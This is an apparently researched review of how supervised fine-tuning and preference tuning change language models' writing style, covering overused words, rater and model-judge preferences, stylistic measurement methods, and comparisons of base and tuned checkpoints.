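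"Nuanced" had the largest increase, more than 8,000%, but this figure is imprecise. The word appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text, or one or two times in total, so one more occurrence would have lowered the percentage sharply. "Radar" rose by about 2,600% because several of the abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct model wrote about it. The rise of "underscore", from 4.3 to 124.9 per million, is more reliable. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of these more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

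These counts can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of SFT. The second step was meant to help separate them by imitating preference raters. Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. Juzek and Ward removed versions with notorious words such as "realm" and kept only those of 90 to 110 words. They scored each remaining version by adding up how much the frequency of its words had increased between the base and Instruct models. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one.

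Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, since technology companies often hire raters there. Each person saw 20 of the pairs and chose the version they preferred overall. The researchers excluded 187 participants, or 46.8%, most of them for failing attention checks. The remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the versions with more of the overused words by 52.4% to 47.6%.

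The exclusions are less of a concern if the excluded participants were choosing at random, because including them would only have pulled the overall preference towards 50%, to about 51.3%. But real rating pools probably include some people who click at random.

A more serious problem is that each participant gave many ratings, so the ratings aren't independent. A simple test that ignores this gives a significant result (p < 0.01). Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs of abstracts, and reported a highly significant result. But that test compares the 52.4% with zero, when it should be compared with 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. By the usual standards, this is compatible with no preference.

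Even if the preference is real, a rate of 52.4% at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by only about 2.6. That figure is for a whole abstract full of these words, so the effect of any single word should be smaller. This makes increases of several thousand percent hard to explain. In pairs where the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", people chose that version only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% in the other pairs. The odds rule would therefore predict a fall in "nuanced", but it had the largest rise of all.

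Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have put participants off because it stood out. This comparison was not planned, though. By 2025, people may also have learned to associate the word with AI. Meta's raters may have had different tastes from the participants, or the rise may have come from SFT. The experiment makes it plausible that raters contribute to the overuse of some words, but it falls well short of showing that they are the main cause.

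The preference is clearer for some sentence patterns. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studies "rather than" in research papers on language technology. It reports that raters in public preference data favour answers that contain the phrase. Open reward models also tended to score a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than without it.

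Zamaraeva and her co-authors also judged how annoying the phrase was in real papers, without knowing where each example came from. Only about one use in ten from 2026 annoyed them, yet about half of the papers from that year contained at least one annoying use. They suspect that a rater credits a single answer for drawing a contrast and never sees how tiresome the habit becomes over a whole text.

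Model judges have similar preferences. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" by comparing original answers with versions that said "Y, not X" or just "Y". Where the correction was unnecessary, three of five reward models scored the original order higher in 68 to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth weakly favored the original order, and the fifth favored the reversed order.

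Two current language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, also judged the answers. Some of the originals rejected an X that nothing in the context had suggested. In these cases, Claude's average preference for the full construction over just "Y" was 0.63 and GPT's was 0.52, where 0.5 is a tie. Neither model's preference changed noticeably when the contrast was needed. Claude had also initially labeled which uses were needed, so the test isn't fully independent of the judge. Still, training on such verdicts would reward the pattern whether or not it served a purpose.

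### Human-like tone

If raters reward some habits that people don't have, do they also penalise writing that sounds like a person? Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, devised a score for this. It uses GPT-2, an early language model, to compare how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said":

HumT(text) = ln[(P(He said + text) + P(She said + text)) / P(It said + text)]

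A greeting such as "Hello!" gets a positive score because it is more likely to come from a person than from an object. Computer code gets a negative score. In general, "I" and warm, sociable words raise the score, while long words and analytical language lower it. The scores agreed significantly with four people's judgements.

Across five preference datasets, the preferred answers scored as less human-like than the rejected answers to the same prompts. The gap was largest in PRISM, at about 4%. Greetings were an exception. People preferred the more human-like greeting by about 3%, though this difference was not statistically significant.

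Differences in answer quality may explain part of the pattern. In one example from the paper, a user asked a weak model its age, and the rejected answer was "i am 30 years old". A rater could reject this for being false without minding its tone. The comparison of averages doesn't adjust for these differences.

Cheng and colleagues then used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on 500 pairs in which the preferred answer sounded less human. The model's answers became less human-like. People chose the new answers for 40% of prompts and the original model's answers for 36%, which isn't a significant difference. Those who liked the new answers praised their directness and disliked hearing an AI express feelings, while others found the original ones friendlier.

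The control condition is more relevant to stylistic drift. The researchers also trained the model on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs, and its answers still became less human-like than the original model's. The experiment was small and the model already had assistant training, but the result shows that ordinary preference data can make a model's writing less human-like even when no one intends it.

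HumT is closer to a measure of personal style than of spelling errors, because it separates the voice of a particular individual from impersonal prose. A carefully spelled letter to a friend could score high and a report full of misspellings could score low, so this evidence doesn't show that raters dislike typos.

The choice of raters also affects which personal styles survive. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared how 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers judged excerpts by expert writers and AI text. When the AI text came from prompting alone, the trained readers preferred the human excerpts for writing quality by roughly eight to one. The general readers favoured the AI text, with odds of about 1.8 to 1, though they barely agreed with one another. If preference raters resemble the general readers,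 tuning would steer models away from the prose that trained writers value.

### Whether tuning changes a judge's taste

Most models that serve as judges have also gone through preference tuning, so typicality bias could reinforce itself. Tuning could make a model's writing more predictable and also make the model favor predictable writing as a judge, and its judgments would then push the next model further in that direction. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this loop in 7-billion-parameter models from OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two open families whose developers had released checkpoints from each training stage.

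Each checkpoint wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured predictability as the average surprise per token under the other family's base model, −ln(q), where q is the probability that model gave the token. The tuned OLMo-2 models wrote stories that were 7 to 9% less surprising than their base model's, and for Zephyr the drop was 24 to 25%. Nearly all of the drop came with SFT, and DPO did not add to it. However, under a family's final model, the DPO stories were less surprising than the SFT ones, so DPO seems to have strengthened patterns specific to that family.

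Every checkpoint then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. The researchers put both stories into a text that ended just before the letter of the "better" response, recorded the model's probabilities for "A" and "B", and repeated this with the stories swapped. They used this method instead of asking for written verdicts because base models can't reliably follow instructions. Holding length constant, they then estimated how the probability of choosing a story changed with its surprise.

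For OLMo-2, each extra unit of surprise per token lowered the probability of a story being chosen by 5.7 percentage points at the base stage, 6.4 after DPO and 6.9 at the final stage. The effect grew with tuning, as expected, but only very slightly. For Zephyr, each extra unit raised the probability by 2.4 points at the base stage and 7.6 after DPO. Only the estimate for the OLMo-2 base model was clearly different from zero. If OLMo-2 judges do prefer predictable stories, most of that preference seems to have existed before any tuning.

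The study used only ten prompts, so it could have missed a real shift. The researchers calculated that tuning might have moved a judge's choices towards the more predictable story by up to 2.7 percentage points on an average pair, and by up to about 5 on the pairs that differed most. If the judge's verdicts served as preference data, even a move from 50% to 52.7% would, under the odds rule, make the favoured stories about three times as common relative to the others at β = 0.1.

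Tuning changed the judges more clearly in other ways. The Zephyr SFT model chose a scrambled story over the intact original 87% of the time when asked which was "more creative", but chose the original 88% of the time when asked which was better. When judging creativity, the fully tuned judges in both families also gave more weight to length and to which story came first than their base models did.

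The stories in each pair always came from different training stages, and models from later stages wrote more predictably. A judge that seems to like predictable prose may therefore like something else about the later models' stories. To avoid this, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build pairs from a single Zephyr model, but when they raised the temperature or picked out its least predictable stories, the results contradicted themselves too often.

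## How changes in style are measured

The preferences of raters and judges suggest which habits should spread during tuning, but researchers have to examine the model's own writing to find out which ones did. They count errors, compare word frequencies, profile a text's grammar, or measure how much a model's answers vary. Each method misses something, and the result also depends on which texts the researchers compare.

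### Error counts

The misspelling rate is the number of words per 100 that a spell-checking program fails to find in a dictionary. Five such words in a 250-word text give a rate of 2.

Such a program misses the error in answer A from the Great Wall example, "No. Its far too narrow to see from that distance", because "its" is also a word. A grammar corrector, which is often itself a language model, can catch errors like this. It rewrites the text, and the researcher counts the words it added, removed or replaced. Changing "Its" to "It's" is one edit in ten words, or 10 per 100. The rate is this high only because the answer is so short, so researchers need to pool many answers.

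In *Who Wrote This?*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o mark the errors in BBC news articles and amateur stories of at least 300 words, and in texts that four language models wrote from the same opening sentences. Most human texts needed 10 to 30 edits. Most model texts needed 0 to 10, often almost none.

They used this difference to build a detector, GECScore, which measures how similar a text is to its corrected version. In the version that worked best, the score reflects the share of neighbouring word pairs that the correction leaves unchanged. Answer A has nine such pairs, and correcting "Its" changes two of them, which gives a score of 7/9, or 0.78. A score above a chosen threshold suggests that a model wrote the text. On average, a model's text scored higher than a human's about 98.6% of the time.

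The edit counts probably overstate human errors. In a 300-word text, 30 edits would mean one for every ten words, which is implausible for edited journalism, although the news articles did contain fewer errors than the stories. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to treat informal grammar and personal habits as errors, and to make fewer corrections to text that resembles their own. When the researchers switched to a smaller model trained specifically to correct grammar, the detector still ranked model text above human text 95% of the time for news and 98% for stories. The gap therefore doesn't depend on using one particular corrector, though its size might.

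The counts are also weak evidence about preference tuning, because they compare models with people. The paper lists one of the four models, Llama 3 70B, under the name of its base version, and the detector distinguished that model's text from human text about as well as it did the tuned models' text. This hints that a model can write with few errors before tuning. However, the sampling settings appear to have limited each choice to the 40 most probable tokens, which would remove many typos regardless of what the model had learned.

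Misspellings can be counted more reliably than punctuation errors or wrongly chosen verbs, so a fall in a model's misspellings is easier to establish. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model each fixed about 95% of misspellings, but only 34 to 75% of wrong punctuation marks and 27 to 48% of wrongly chosen verbs. The models also made more unwarranted changes to punctuation and verb choice than to spelling.

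### Frequency ratios

To find verbal habits, researchers count how often each word appears per million words in two sets of text and divide one rate by the other. The method works equally well for punctuation. If a tuned model uses 12 dashes per thousand words and its base model uses 3, the ratio is 4.

Rare words can produce very large ratios, as "nuanced" did in Juzek and Ward's counts. Suppose a base model writes "gossamer" once in two million words, and the tuned model writes it 40 times in the same amount of text. The ratio is 40, an increase of 3,900%. If the base model had happened to use the word twice, the increase would be 1,900%. If it had never used the word, the ratio would be undefined. A rise in "however" from 1,000 to 1,500 uses per million words is an increase of only 50%, but it adds 500 uses per million, compared with about 20 for "gossamer".

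Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, therefore reported two numbers for each word in millions of biomedical abstracts. Where p is the share of abstracts from 2024 that contain the word, and q is the share that the trend before ChatGPT predicted,

ratio = p/q  and  gap = p − q

"Delves" had a ratio of 28. "Potential" was already common, so its ratio was unremarkable, but it had a gap of 4.5 percentage points. The analysis also excluded any word that appeared in fewer than one abstract in 10,000, because small numbers can dominate the results without such a cut-off. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found that abstracts containing two words from one list of suspicious terms became six times more common in 2023. But the baseline was 122 papers, so the increase was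 only about 600 papers in a database that covers about six million a year.

Counting the texts that contain a word, rather than its total uses, limits the effect of a single unusual document. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024), the base version of Llama 3 8B used the name "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one document.

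A statistical test can show whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, used the log-likelihood score, which compares each count with the count expected if both sets of text used the word equally often. For two sets of the same size, with counts a and b and an expected count E = (a + b)/2, the score is

2 × [a × ln(a/E) + b × ln(b/E)]

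For "gossamer", with counts of 1 and 40, the score is 47, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. The rise is almost certainly real, although its size is very uncertain. With counts of 1 and 5, the score is 2.9, so the 400% increase could easily be due to chance. Researchers who test a whole vocabulary need a stricter threshold, because 5% of tests on unchanged words will exceed 3.84.

A significant ratio doesn't explain why a word became more common. The tuned Llama models overused "continuation" partly because some of their answers began with "Here is the continuation of the text", which is a reply to the prompt rather than evidence of their prose style. Lists of known words also go out of date. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes earlier findings that "delve" became less frequent in research papers after people began to discuss it as a sign of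 AI writing, while less famous words kept rising. A researcher who tracked only "delve" might conclude that AI-associated words in general were becoming less common.

### Grammatical profiles

Some stylistic habits involve sentence structure rather than particular words. In 1988, the linguist Douglas Biber listed 67 features, including past-tense verbs, passives, and nouns made from other words, such as "development". Software tags these features and calculates how often each occurs.

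One grammatical feature used to measure style is the present participial clause, as in "The Wall follows the ridge, blending into the landscape." Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used such clauses 5.3 times as often as people did when it continued the same texts. The tuned versions of Llama 3 also overused them, while the base versions stayed closer to the human rate. Counting individual words would not reveal this pattern, because the verbs differ each time.

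Biber also grouped features that tend to rise and fall together into six dimensions. Stories, for example, usually contain many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, and both raise a text's score for narrative. If a text is one standard deviation above average in past-tense verbs and 1.5 standard deviations above in third-person pronouns, these two features add 2.5 points to its score. Another dimension separates personal, interactive language from dense information, and another separates references that depend on the situation ("over there") from explicit ones.

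A raw shift on one of these scales is hard to interpret, because a person's style can also change halfway through a text. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used this natural variation as a yardstick. They gave models the first 500 words of human texts in many genres and compared each continuation with what the person had actually written next. For each dimension, they calculated

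b = average of (human second part − model continuation) / standard error of (human second part − human first part)

They then combined the six values into one score for each model by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

The standard error in this formula measures uncertainty about an average over the whole collection, not the difference between two parts of a typical text. Suppose a model's average shift across 400 texts is 3 points, with a standard error of 0.2. Then b is 15, so the shift is unmistakable across the collection. But the differences between the two parts of individual texts have a standard deviation of 4 points, so a 3-point shift would be unremarkable in any single text.

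In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human style overall. Its average shift was comparable to the difference between the two parts of the human texts. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, also did well, especially on explicit reference, where most models overshot, but it shifted significantly on three of the six dimensions. Most models moved towards dense information and away from personal, interactive language. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, which received nearly identical scores.

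These results suggest that tuning moves a model's grammar away from human habits, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The tuned models needed an instruction to continue the text and the base models didn't, so part of the shift could come from the instruction. The tuned models had also been through every stage of assistant training, so the benchmark can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

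Averages can hide changes too. If a model makes half of its texts more narrative and the other half less so, the average shift can be zero. Biber's features also don't include spelling mistakes, so a model could match the human profile perfectly without making any typos.

### Measures of variety

The theory of preference tuning predicts that common forms will crowd out rare ones. Testing this requires many answers and a measure of how much they differ. Suppose a model answers a question about the Wall with "Great question! No." three times and "Nope, too thin." once.

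The simplest measure is the share of distinct n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

The four answers contain eight two-word runs, of which four are different, so distinct-2 is 0.5. This measure depends heavily on the amount of text. If the model gave the same four answers a hundred times, there would be four different runs out of 800, and the score would drop to 0.005, although the mix of answers had not changed. Misspellings such as "questoin" raise the score by creating new runs, so a fall in distinct-n after tuning could partly reflect better spelling.

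Other measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The distance between two answers is usually one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The mean pairwise distance is the average over all pairs of answers. An embedding trained to capture meaning would place the four answers close together, because they all mean the same thing, and the average would be near zero. If an embedding instead treated the first three answers as identical and the fourth as unrelated to them, three of the six pairs would have a distance of 1 and the average would be 0.5.

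According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an analysis of more than 880,000 texts found that language models are making people's writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning. A measure of meaning would miss this change, which is a serious problem for research on style. Researchers who study personal style or verbal habits should instead use embeddings that capture style.

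Mean pairwise distance also becomes less sensitive as variety increases. In a large sample with two equally common and completely different kinds of answer, it is about 0.5. With four kinds it is 0.75, and with eight it is only 0.875. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that doubles each time, from 2 to 4 to 8. It starts with a table of the similarities between every pair of answers, divided by the number of answers. The eigenvalues of this table, written λ, are numbers that sum to one and show how the answers divide into independent groups. The score is

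Vendi score = e^(−Σ λ ln λ)

If the fourth answer about the Wall shares nothing with the other three, the eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25 and two zeros. The score is then 1.75, meaning the four answers are equivalent to 1.75 completely different ones. If the similarity measure captures only meaning, the score is close to 1.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures of this type in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They used collections in which they controlled the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, and how different the categories were. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several others on all three. Graph entropy, which first links the texts into a network, did best overall. The real texts in this test varied by Wikipedia topic, so the ranking may not hold for style.

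None of these scores measures whether a change is an improvement. For example, a model's writing can become less varied because it stops making typos or because it starts every answer with the same compliment.

### Choices that change the answer

The apparent effect of tuning can depend on whether researchers compare a tuned model with people or with a base model. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) had models write opening paragraphs for New York Times articles. They classified words by grammatical behaviour and measured the variety of classes with the Shannon index, −Σ p ln p, where p is each class's share of the text. The older base models had more variety than the journalists, and the newer tuned models had less. Comparing the tuned models only with the journalists would therefore understate the drop in variety from base to tuned models. But the two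 groups of models also differed in age, developer and prompt, so tuning may not explain the whole drop.

A model's ranking can also depend on register, the variety of language that suits a situation. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, compared seven tuned models with people in conversation, academic papers, how-to articles, stories and news. They used Biber's 67 features but compared whole distributions instead of averages, with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

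MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts

If the three averages are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the result is 0.3. Identical distributions give zero. For a baseline, the researchers repeatedly compared two separate samples of human texts, and the result was almost always below about 0.0025.

Every model was further from people than this in every register. Qwen models came closest in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in academic papers and how-to articles. Model size did not determine the ranking. The models' features varied less than people's in every register except conversation, where they varied more. A single score across all registers would have hidden these differences. Because every model was tuned, the results can't show how much of the distance came from tuning.

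Style is also harder to measure reliably in short texts. Nieth and colleagues cut all their texts to about 400 tokens, roughly the minimum for stable Biber features, but most chatbot answers are shorter than that. GECScore also becomes less reliable, and at around 100 words, some ways of calculating the similarity gave the right ranking only about 80% of the time.

Asking a model to continue someone's diary tests whether it can keep up an odd personal style, while asking it to write a diary entry tests its default style. Tuning could change the default without affecting the ability. Nieth and colleagues therefore described the situation to the models instead of giving them the start of the text. They tried rewording these descriptions only for conversation, where it changed the distances but not the ranking of the models. They also had every answer begin with "Certainly, here is my answer:",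 so a habit of opening with "Great question!" could hardly have appeared in their data.

Milička and colleagues found a much larger effect when they gave GPT-3.5 the long system prompt that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. Its style was then closer to that of GPT-4 models than to its own under a short prompt. Temperature had no consistent effect on the grammatical scores, though it can strongly affect how often a model makes rare slips.

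To count errors, researchers must also decide what an error is. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, found no agreed definition of a misspelling. Sociolinguists often prefer the term "spelling variation", since people may respell words to express identity, represent a dialect or avoid censorship. Typing "wooow" for emphasis isn't an error, nor is writing "labour" in Britain or "labor" in the United States.

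A spell-checker with an American dictionary would count "labour" as a mistake. If tuning made a model switch from British to American spelling and drop its slang, the measured error rate would fall even with as many real typos as before. Researchers can reduce this problem by accepting all standard spellings and checking a sample of flagged words by hand.

### What each instrument can detect

None of these instruments tests whether an answer is true. Answer B in the example about the Wall contains no misspellings, and its false claim is in ordinary English. To find out how often a model repeats the myth, researchers need to check each response against the correct answer.

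| Instrument | Surface errors | Verbal habits | Errors of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings per 100 words | Yes, unless the result is another real word | No | No |
| Grammar-corrector edits | Yes, but mixed with informal style | Only if the corrector treats them as errors | No |
| Frequency ratios | Only misspellings common enough to count | Yes, for words, phrases and punctuation | No |
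| Biber's features | No | Yes, for grammatical constructions | No |
| Distinct n-grams | Indirectly, because typos raise the score | Repetition, but not which phrase causes it | No |
| Embedding distance and Vendi score | Only if the similarity measure responds to spelling | Loss of variety, if the similarity measure captures style | No, though they can show that answers agree |

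## Models compared before and after preference tuning

Researchers study how tuning changes a model's writing by giving the opening of a human text to a base model and to its tuned version, then comparing both continuations with what the person wrote next. Because the topic, genre and model family are held constant, any difference between the two models should come from the training between the two checkpoints, which usually includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference tuning.

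### One opening, three continuations

Anand, Singh and colleagues applied this design to eight pairs of base and tuned models in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026). They took 100 openings of about 75 to 100 tokens from each of five genres: scientific abstracts, short stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human one.

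Their first measure, overlap density, reflects how much of a text consists of word sequences that already exist elsewhere. For each word i in a text of N words, a program finds the longest run of words that starts there and also appears in a reference collection. If ℓ_i is the number of words in that run, then

overlap density = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_N) / N

If the collection contains "the wall is" but not "is purple", the runs that start at the four words of "the wall is purple" have lengths of 3, 2, 1 and 1, so the density is 1.75. The actual collection held about 3.5 terabytes of web pages, books, papers, news and forum posts, mostly from before 2023, when chatbot text was still rare.

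| Genre | Person | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| Short stories | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

The order is the same in every genre. The human figures are probably too high because the collection includes some of the sources of the human texts, so the comparison between base and tuned models is more informative. Tuned models scored 31% lower than base models on news but only 6% lower on opinion pieces, which the collection covers least well. Base models sometimes recite passages from their training data, and the measure detects this only if the collection contains the passage. Part of the drop may therefore occur because tuned models recite less.

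Overlap density isn't a useful measure of typos either. A typo usually breaks up a matching run and lowers the score, so a base model that made more typos would score more like a tuned one.

Anand and colleagues also ran seven programs that classify text as human or AI-written. The most accurate, Pangram, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts but only 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Only Fast-DetectGPT didn't show this gap, and it was unreliable on human text. Since machines wrote both sets of texts, Pangram seems to respond mainly to the style of tuned assistants. Its developers may have trained it largely on chatbot output, so a high rate shows how much the texts resemble a chatbot's, which isn't quite the same as how different they are from human writing.

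Like Milička and colleagues in their benchmark, Anand and colleagues gave instructions only to the tuned models and raw text to the base models. As a check, they also gave the same raw text to both models in three pairs of base and tuned models. Detection rates were still higher for the tuned models, by 90 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, 51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 31 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For Qwen, at least, the instruction may account for much of the usual gap. But tuned models write noticeably worse when they continue raw text, which could also affect the detectors.

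Anand and colleagues examined eleven tuned models and found that, in most of them, a single direction in the model's internal activity accounted for a large part of the style that Pangram detects. In Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, two open model families, the same kind of direction accounted for very little of it.

Reinhart and colleagues reached a similar result with grammar alone. They had each of six models, two base versions of Llama 3 and four tuned models, continue 12,000 human texts ranging from podcast transcripts to academic papers. They then trained classifiers to separate human from model text using Biber's grammatical features. A simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature was right about 75% of the time for the base models, where guessing would give 50%, and typically 93 to 98% of the time for the tuned models. Text from the base models was also harder to tell from human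 text with a more flexible classifier, which can combine features.

They also tested the classifiers on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, which was not used in their training. Classifiers trained on text from the base models did no better than chance, while those trained on text from the tuned models did. So tuned models from different companies seem to share grammatical patterns that the Llama base models lack.

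The vocabulary changed too. Llama 3 70B Instruct used "unease" 63 times as often as people did and "palpable" 47 times as often. The base version's most overused words were "bananas" and "paperback", which seem to come from a few repetitive documents. Tuned models also used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did, so assistant training apparently does remove this kind of human roughness. Model size made little difference, as the 8B and 70B versions had much the same grammatical profile.

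Averages across genres can hide where the change happens. When Milička and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 with a version that continues text, fiction had shifted clearly on two of Biber's dimensions, while news and academic writing had hardly changed. Neither version was a true base model, so this is only tentative evidence that studies of news alone may understate the drift.

### Two generations of news writers

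Even in news, the difference can be large. In their comparison of New York Times journalists with older and newer models, Gude and colleagues found a change in the shape of sentences as well as the drop in variety of word classes:

| | Journalists | Older base models | Newer tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length (tokens) | 22 | 18–19 | 26–30 |
| Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | 32–33% | 35–39% | 1–4% |
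| Sentence fragments | 12–13% | 10–13% | 2% |

A fragment, such as "Not a chance.", lacks the parts of a full sentence. Strict teachers mark fragments as errors, but journalists use them freely. The base models produced short sentences and fragments about as often as the journalists did, while the tuned models almost stopped producing them. This is probably the clearest case in these comparisons of a human irregularity that the base models copied and the tuned models lost.

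The prompts may have contributed to the difference. The older models continued from a headline and a few words, whereas the newer ones were told to act as a professional journalist and write a paragraph of several sentences. Mistral 7B is the closest to a matched pair, since the study included both an older base version and a newer tuned version. Its fragments fell from 13% to 2% and its short sentences from 38% to 4%, which is consistent with the other models.

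Gude and colleagues noticed that the newer models avoided names, dates and measurements, and suspect that training against false statements is the cause. If so, some of the blandness of tuned text is a side effect of caution about facts rather than a result of raters preferring bland wording. The newer models also used a narrower range of punctuation. GPT-4o wrote very few dashes, semicolons or quotations, although many people regard the dash as a mark of AI writing.

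### Which stage is responsible

All of these comparisons span the whole of assistant training. People have disagreed since at least 2023 about whether SFT or preference tuning causes most of the change. The 2023 dispute was about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that strongly favoured 97 when users asked it to pick a number between 0 and 100. Many blamed RLHF, but OpenAI later revealed that it had trained the model by fine-tuning on highly rated samples, without RLHF.

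*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a forum post from the AI company Conjecture, therefore compared the model with its base model and with text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared in the RLHF model. On four prompts, none of the three models was consistently more certain of its answer. The post argues that this should not be surprising, because RLHF penalizes straying from the reference model and ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't.

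Commenters on the post objected to its measure. One, who had generated many poems with both models, found the RLHF model far more monotonous and pointed out that a model can have many possible next words at every step and still end every story with a wedding party. The objection seems right to me for prose, but the post did show that sameness in a model's output doesn't prove it was trained with RLHF.

 

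This model is also hard to classify as either SFT or preference-tuned, because it was trained by SFT on answers that raters had scored highly.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked how varied the answers were at every stage of Olmo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from three lines of training. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models. The Instruct line learned from a broader mixture, including answers by several GPT models. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning (RL) that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The RL-Zero line went straight from the base model to RL. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, and the researchers measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, then averaged the results over 15 tasks.

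| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

Changes are given in percentage points of the base model's variety. In the Think line, SFT caused nearly all the loss, leaving little variety for DPO to remove. DPO contributed much more to the loss in the Instruct line.

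The figure of −38 compares Instruct's SFT with the base model, but that training started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62%, so the second round of SFT restored 24 points. The same method first reduced variety and then increased it, which supports the main conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that the training data matter at least as much as the method. It may also explain why the earlier papers they recount attributed sameness to DPO in stories, to the reward step in other creative tasks, and to SFT in reasoning.

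However, the study is mostly about variety in what the answers mean, and variety in wording changed differently. On story prompts, the Think line's variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so the tuned model told more similar stories in more varied language. Losing some of the variety in meaning also did no harm, because it consisted of wrong answers. On one set of programming tasks, only 38% of the drop remained when the researchers counted only correct answers.

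Anand and colleagues measured how much Pangram's detection rate depended on the single internal direction at each training stage. For Tülu 3, it was 12 to 59 percentage points after SFT, depending on genre, 0 to 12 after DPO and 0 to 28 after the final RL stage. They conclude that SFT introduces the most stable part of the style. But these numbers measure how much of the style lies along one direction at each stage, not how much style the stage added. If DPO spread the style across many directions, the figure would fall even if the style grew stronger. Olmo 3 also doesn't follow Tülu 3's pattern, because removing the direction after SFT raised the detection rate in four of the five genres.

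Other evidence points to SFT as the source of some traits. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment with very short stories, nearly all of the increase in predictability came with SFT. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured one kind of error of judgement, confident wrong answers to short questions, at each stage of Tülu 3. These made up 0.28% of answers for the base model, 1.16% after SFT, 2.79% after DPO and 3.83% after RL. SFT multiplied the rate by about four and DPO by only 2.4, but DPO added more percentage points. The models also became more certain at each stage, so some of the increase may be mistakes that earlier versions made with less confidence.

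At least one verbal habit doesn't seem to come automatically from either stage of training. Peng and colleagues counted the Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction in the output of 12 open checkpoints of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, including DPO versions of Tülu 3 and OLMo-2. Ten of them used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters. The human rate was 0.94, and the commercial models' rates ranged from 2.4 to 8.7. The difference must come from the commercial models' data, methods or size.

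Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also pass on the effects of preference tuning. When a developer fine-tunes a model on answers by GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned with RLHF, the new model can learn the preferences of GPT-4's raters without being trained on any preference pairs. A change that appears at SFT may therefore have begun with another model's preference tuning, and comparing checkpoints of the new model alone can't reveal this.

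### Planting a habit in the preference data

Experiments can avoid the problem by starting from a fixed SFT model and changing only the preferences. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this for bold text and lists. They took about 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, after removing every example that contained the formatting under study. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the formatting and the rejected one was the same answer without it, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

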